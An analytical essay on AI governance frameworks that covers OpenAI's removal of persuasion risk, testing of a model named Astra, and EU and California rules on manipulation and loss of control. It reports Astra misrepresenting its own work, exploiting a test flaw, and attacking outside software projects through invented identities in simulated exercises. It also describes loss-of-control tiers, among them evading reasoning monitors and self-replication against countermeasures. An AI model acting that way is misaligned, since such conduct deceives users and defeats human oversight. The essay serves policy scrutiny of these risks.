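The promise also depends on what OpenAI counts as a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn reported that the company released GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen told them that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. Putting persuasion back on the list would not have helped with a model that OpenAI did not count as frontier.

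OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. It gave no rating for persuasion, which was no longer a listed risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which sets out the seven most important points about the launch, does not mention persuasion either.

In biology alone, OpenAI used four tests for the High threshold and four for Critical, and had the nonprofit SecureBio run its own. OpenAI also reported results from two older tests one last time before retiring them. In one of these, the model was not supposed to be told that each question had only one right answer among five, but a setting in the test environment had a name that included "single_true". Some unfinished versions of the model detected this flaw.

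OpenAI replaced the two tests with three new ones, even though it found the pass marks difficult to set and had to rely partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. While a risk is listed, somebody has to replace a test that turns out to be poor. OpenAI had found its persuasion tests inadequate in February 2025, but after April the framework no longer required it to replace them.

Astra's card does cover several kinds of behavior close to persuasion. OpenAI measured how often the model misled users about its own work, for example by claiming to have checked something it had not. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs Astra attacked outside software projects, with methods that included inventing identities and making honest contributions first to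 win the developers' trust.

Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These attempts at manipulation are worrying, but other language models simulated everything outside Astra, so the exercise can't show whether a real developer would have been fooled. The institute noted that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and that it was unclear how much this affected what the model did.

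None of these tests measures how well Astra can change a person's beliefs, which was the question the old category asked.

### Emotional reliance came back as a separate test

One part of the problem did return to testing before release as "emotional reliance", which means depending on a chatbot for support or company in a way that can harm someone or crowd out other relationships. OpenAI had studied ordinary users' emotional use of ChatGPT in early 2025, and when it dropped persuasion it said it would keep studying its models' "relational" capabilities. In late 2025 it decided to add emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests.

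OpenAI's investigators look for operators with bad intentions, whose accounts the company can close. That doesn't work when a lonely user gradually comes to rely on ChatGPT, because there is no operator. OpenAI instead needs to fix the model's own behavior, which it can do in training.

OpenAI tested Astra for emotional reliance in two ways. In the first, simulated users held long conversations with the model and tried to get it to break OpenAI's policies. Each conversation changed with Astra's replies, so a problem could develop over many exchanges. OpenAI then calculated the share of the model's messages that stayed within policy.

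If Astra sent 40 messages in a conversation and one of them encouraged the user to drop their friends, the conversation would still score 97.5% on that measure. The average could therefore be high even if a fair number of conversations went wrong once. But OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the failure rate should be much lower in ordinary use.

The second set of tests concerned users under 18, for whom OpenAI sets stricter limits. Astra is not supposed to engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. With users of any age, it should not encourage relationships that are exclusive or create dependency. OpenAI reported that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both sets of tests.

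OpenAI now routinely tests its models for emotional reliance, but it does not have to test each model for Research Categories such as sandbagging and autonomous replication. However, the emotional reliance results do not count toward a capability threshold, so the framework sets no consequence for a bad score.

The tests also differ from the old ones in that they check what Astra does by default with a vulnerable user, rather than how good it would be at making someone dependent if a romance scammer told it to, or how much it could then get that person to do. A model could pass all of these tests and still be extremely persuasive when someone uses it to do harm.

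### Is monitoring enough?

OpenAI has never fully explained why monitoring after release should work better for persuasion than testing before release, but its remarks from February 2025 provide most of an argument. If the danger depends on how an operator targets people, spreads the material and keeps at it, then much of the evidence exists only once the operator has started. OpenAI may learn more from one account that writes the same message in the voices of thirty invented citizens than from any score on a game. Since opinions usually change slowly, OpenAI would often have time to act.

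I find no fault with this as a case for monitoring. As a case against testing it is much weaker.

Monitoring happens after a model is released, so it can't stop the release. By the time investigators find that a new model is unusually good at manipulating people, millions may be using it, and withdrawing a popular product costs a company far more than delaying an unreleased one.

OpenAI also sees only part of an operation. It can read what an account asks for, but it can't see what happens after the operator copies the text to another site. If the company released a model's weights, people could run the model on their own computers, where OpenAI would see nothing. Releasing an existing model's weights is a reason to reassess the model for a Tracked Category, but it doesn't trigger any assessment for persuasion.

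The framework gives a good reason not to wait for evidence from real use. OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new risks may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". A model far more persuasive than any before it would pose such a risk.

OpenAI can keep a risk in its framework and also use monitoring as a safeguard against it. For biological weapons, it accepts monitoring as a safeguard, but it has to decide in advance how to measure whether the monitoring works and how well it must perform. It might have testers try to open accounts undetected, or measure how quickly staff respond to an alert. Its Safety Advisory Group then judges the evidence before release. OpenAI also monitors for influence operations, but the framework doesn't require it to show anyone beforehand that this monitoring is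 good enough.

Suppose an operator opens 200 accounts and OpenAI quickly closes 90% of them. The remaining 20 each hold 500 conversations a day, or 10,000 in total. The operation affects 10 people a day if one conversation in 1,000 changes what somebody does, and 500 if one in 20 does. Monitoring can help OpenAI estimate the number of conversations, but OpenAI needs experiments on people to estimate the effect of each one.

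Those experiments would have to be better than the old ones. The unnamed researcher who defended OpenAI's decision to Goldman and Kahn was right that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Extra training can also make a model much more persuasive, as the experiments in *Science* showed, so a test of the standard model could understate what a determined operator could achieve with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a similar complaint about the whole framework, saying it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose).

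These difficulties are a reason not to block a release because of one score, but they don't justify having no duty to test. OpenAI could run a persuasion study on each major model, publish the result and have SAG review it, without setting a score that would block release. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI wrote it to address legal requirements.

Such a study would be useful for OpenAI's "dots", a product from late September 2026. Dots are always-on agents that can follow up by text message, email and Slack. OpenAI added an appendix about them to Astra's card. It tested whether malicious emails could hijack them and whether they stayed within their instructions over a long series of tasks. Its preparedness ratings for dots cover biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity. The framework did not require OpenAI to test whether an assistant that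 keeps getting in touch is more persuasive than one that waits for a question, although repeated exposure was one of the things its persuasion tests had missed in 2025.

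## How regulation put dropped risks back into company documents

In May 2026, thirteen months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it published the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF), which covers harmful manipulation. The Preparedness Framework still left persuasion out. The FGF explains how OpenAI meets European and Californian rules, and the European rules require companies to assess the risk of manipulation.

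### Four risks that signatories cannot leave out

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 basic computing operations. The EU Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way.

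Under the Code's safety chapter, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website as *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must search for large-scale risks its model could create. It must also assess four specific risks, whatever the search finds:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN).** A model could make attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
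- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code lists self-replication among the possible causes, along with deception and power-seeking.
- **Cyber offense.** A model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model could help someone distort the behavior or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

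Companies had dropped or demoted several of these risks, including persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and self-replication.

The Code also treats slow and poorly understood harms differently than OpenAI's five criteria do. A risk that develops quickly or is hard to reverse is more likely to count as systemic (the Code's term for the risks it covers), but neither trait is required. The Code recognizes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and it requires companies to assess manipulation even though the tests for it are immature.

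For each of the four risks, a company that signs the Code must run model evaluations, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and monitor the model after release. It must also define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Code allows different criteria only for other risks that the company has identified, and only if tiers don't suit them. The company may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

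### California requires reasons for changes

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, notes that the act creates civil penalties for violations.

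The act defines catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and what the model does. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

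Manipulation is not on that list. METR compared the two sets of rules and also found it only in the European ones. The listed crimes do include theft by false pretense, so an enormous scam that an AI agent ran by itself could qualify, but a propaganda campaign run by people with an AI model's help would not.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act does not define the term. Removing an entire risk would be material on almost any reading. It is less clear whether replacing the tasks in a test, as Anthropic once did for replication, would count.

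The act sets no standard for how good the justification must be, so OpenAI's short 2025 paragraph about persuasion might well have been enough. The duty to follow the published framework is the stronger protection. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out this duty and also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer may redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

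### What OpenAI added to the FGF

OpenAI uses the FGF as its legally required framework in California and as the public summary of a fuller framework for the EU. The FGF covers all four of the Code's risks, and the risks it lists only partly overlap with those in the Preparedness Framework.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | FGF |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category | Three tiers |
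| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked Category | Three tiers, as part of CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Named as part of CBRN, with no tiers of their own |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked Category | Part of loss of control |
| Autonomy, replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards | Research Categories | Partly covered by the loss-of-control tiers |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Named, with no tiers |

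OpenAI's entry on manipulation has very little detail. OpenAI defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The entry mentions manipulating public opinion but leaves out the Code's references to beliefs and to high-stakes decision-makers.

OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and says that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but the entry contains no tier. Google DeepMind also calls its manipulation level exploratory, but it describes the level and what the company must do when a model reaches it.

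OpenAI repeats a view it hinted at in 2025, that many of these risks are better handled by safeguards such as monitoring after release than by testing models beforehand, though the Code requires both. OpenAI also says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, but that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from the other three risks.

OpenAI may still be following the Code. A company must give its unredacted framework to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of approving it, but the public version can be much shorter. For example, the full framework must forecast when the company's models will reach the next tier for each risk, and the FGF contains no such forecasts. The unpublished version could also contain a manipulation tier.

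Even a fuller document would probably not contain a measurable tier for manipulation. OpenAI admitted that it was still developing its approach, and if it had such a tier in May 2026, it would probably have mentioned it in the public summary. The entry put manipulation back into an OpenAI safety document but did not restore a published threshold or a clear commitment to test for it before release.

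### The loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI did much more to address loss of control. At Tier 1, a model can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it behaves deceptively only in narrow situations where testers prompt it to. At Tier 2, it performs about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. For example, it might plant a software vulnerability that an expert reviewer would miss.

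A Tier 3 model is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is evading human control. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is close to the old threat model for autonomous replication.

These tiers cover much of what OpenAI had moved to its Research Categories. Tier 1 includes underperforming on a test, Tier 2 includes exploiting gaps in monitoring, and Tier 3 includes working for long periods without human direction. Because these abilities are on one scale, OpenAI could jointly consider a model's skill, independence and ability to hide what it is doing.

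Combining them also makes the tiers harder to apply. Suppose a model can rent servers and keep thousands of copies of itself running while hosting companies try to remove them, but it is only an average programmer and a poor scientist. It matches OpenAI's Tier 3 example of acquiring resources but does not outperform the best experts at most complex projects. The FGF doesn't specify whether one dangerous ability is enough, so OpenAI would have to decide.

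The FGF also never names self-replication. The Code lists it among the causes of loss of control, but OpenAI's shorter version of that list omits it and mentions self-improvement twice. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, the only one of these abilities it already tracked.

The FGF doesn't assign specific safeguards to each loss-of-control tier, so it is unclear what would happen at each one. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but a model rated High in a Tracked Category also needs specific safeguards before release. The loss-of-control tiers add to OpenAI's published commitments, but they are less demanding than they first appear.

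### Fifty deaths or thousands

OpenAI sets a far lower threshold for severe harm in its FGF than in its Preparedness Framework. The FGF's definition includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident.

Suppose a group uses a model to convince residents of a coastal city that a hurricane evacuation order is a hoax. The model writes personal messages and answers people's doubts. Eighty people who would otherwise have evacuated stay and drown.

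| Document | Measure of harm | Would these deaths meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No, because there are too few |
| FGF | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Yes, if the model contributed materially |
| California's act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed conduct | No, because people ran the campaign and manipulation is not listed |
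| EU Code | No figure | Possibly, because the campaign targeted a large population |

The FGF's $1 billion figure is lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but it applies to a single event. If criminals used a model to commit 40,000 separate frauds of $5 million each, the $200 billion total would be severe enough for the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't require a single event. No single fraud would reach the FGF's figure, although OpenAI's definition of severe harm is open-ended enough that it could still cover the frauds.

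OpenAI's casualty threshold is also slightly narrower than California's because it includes only deaths. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 300 would meet the act's threshold but not the one in the FGF. The difference may not matter much, since OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as the act defines them.

In biology, the lower figure for harm did not lead to lower capability thresholds. The Tier 2 test of how much a model helps novices is almost the same as the test for High in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 closely follows Critical. OpenAI therefore applies nearly the same thresholds to a biological attack that kills 60 people as to one that kills thousands.

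This may be reasonable, because a novice who can make a known pathogen might kill either number of people. But it means the FGF's lower severity figure matters most for risks that the Preparedness Framework left out, such as manipulation, and OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation.

### How OpenAI changes the FGF

Proposals to change OpenAI's FGF can come from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are needed.

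OpenAI then presents material changes "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the company responsible for following the Code in Europe. OpenAI does not say that either must approve the changes first, or who gives final approval. Within 30 days of a material update, OpenAI must publish the changes and the reasons for them in a changelog.

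If someone at OpenAI proposed deleting the manipulation entry, the legal department would presumably object that the Code requires signatories to assess that risk. If OpenAI deleted it anyway, both boards would hear about it, and OpenAI would publish a reason and send the revised framework to the AI Office. OpenAI had no comparable legal obligation when it dropped persuasion in April 2025.

OpenAI's use of two documents weakens this protection. It has designated the FGF, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the Californian act. It could therefore argue that it may remove a Tracked Category from the Preparedness Framework without publishing a justification, as long as the FGF stays the same. A regulator might disagree, particularly because the FGF refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides whether to deploy a model.

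The paper *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that separate compliance frameworks are unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's choice to keep one document. A single framework is easier to follow and gives legal force to more of the company's promises.

OpenAI's main argument for separation is that a voluntary policy can go further than the law. Its Preparedness Framework, for instance, doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model. A company may also promise less if every promise becomes enforceable. This is a fair point about ambitious new commitments, but a poor reason to keep the basic list of risks in a document the company can change without a legal duty to explain why.

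### One document or two at other companies

Anthropic also chose to have two separate documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced as covering cyber offense, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. Anthropic now says the framework covers manipulation, and calls it the compliance framework for California's act "and other regulatory requirements". Since California's act does not cover manipulation, the European Code is the most likely reason for the addition.

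The compliance framework also covers cyber operations and nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic dropped from its voluntary policy in February 2026. Someone who read only the voluntary policy would therefore be misled about what Anthropic examines.

Google kept a single framework and had less to add. It had already added harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the Code. The timing suggests the Code may have influenced the decision, although Google DeepMind attributed it to its own research. The April 2026 edition organizes Google's work into steps much like the Code's, from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. Google's closest equivalent to loss of control is its combined domain for misalignment and machine-learning research.

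The Code's effect is clearest at xAI. On 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework to comply with California's act. The framework had two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, xAI (2026) replaced these with four main domains that match the Code's, and credited the Code in footnotes.

xAI had already tested a model for manipulation when it added its new entry on the risk, but the entry has little detail. The company wrote separate subsections on how it addresses CBRN weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but none on manipulation. It also called exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative" and noted that many depend on cyber skills it already tracks, such as a model's ability to copy itself secretly across servers. OpenAI made a similar assumption when it excluded tracked capabilities from its definition of replication.

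Meta declined to sign the Code, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act, as METR notes. Meta's newer framework nevertheless lists loss of control, which California's act also covers, and massive fraud, which overlaps with manipulation. Meta has more freedom than a signatory in how it defines and measures these risks.

The Future of Life Institute compared companies' frameworks with the Code's four risks in *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), before most of these changes. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) acknowledges that companies published and updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth". The manipulation entries at OpenAI and xAI support that criticism, because the rules got the risk into both documents but neither company has published a detailed plan for dealing with it.

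### What the European Commission can do

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require safeguards and restrict a model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers could matter a great deal for manipulation because the AI Office can see frameworks that the public cannot. It could check whether OpenAI's full framework contains a measurable tier for manipulation and ask for one if it doesn't. OpenAI could respond that it complies with the Act in another way, since the Code is only one route to compliance, but it would have to explain why monitoring after release is enough.

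The AI Office discussed monitoring with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026. According to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a report by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, the office believes data on how people use a model can "complement" tests before release. OpenAI's preference for monitoring "rather than" such tests is hard to reconcile with that view.

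As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have taken any public action over a company's entry on manipulation. It may not have enough specialists to examine every framework closely. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that it needed many more highly qualified staff.
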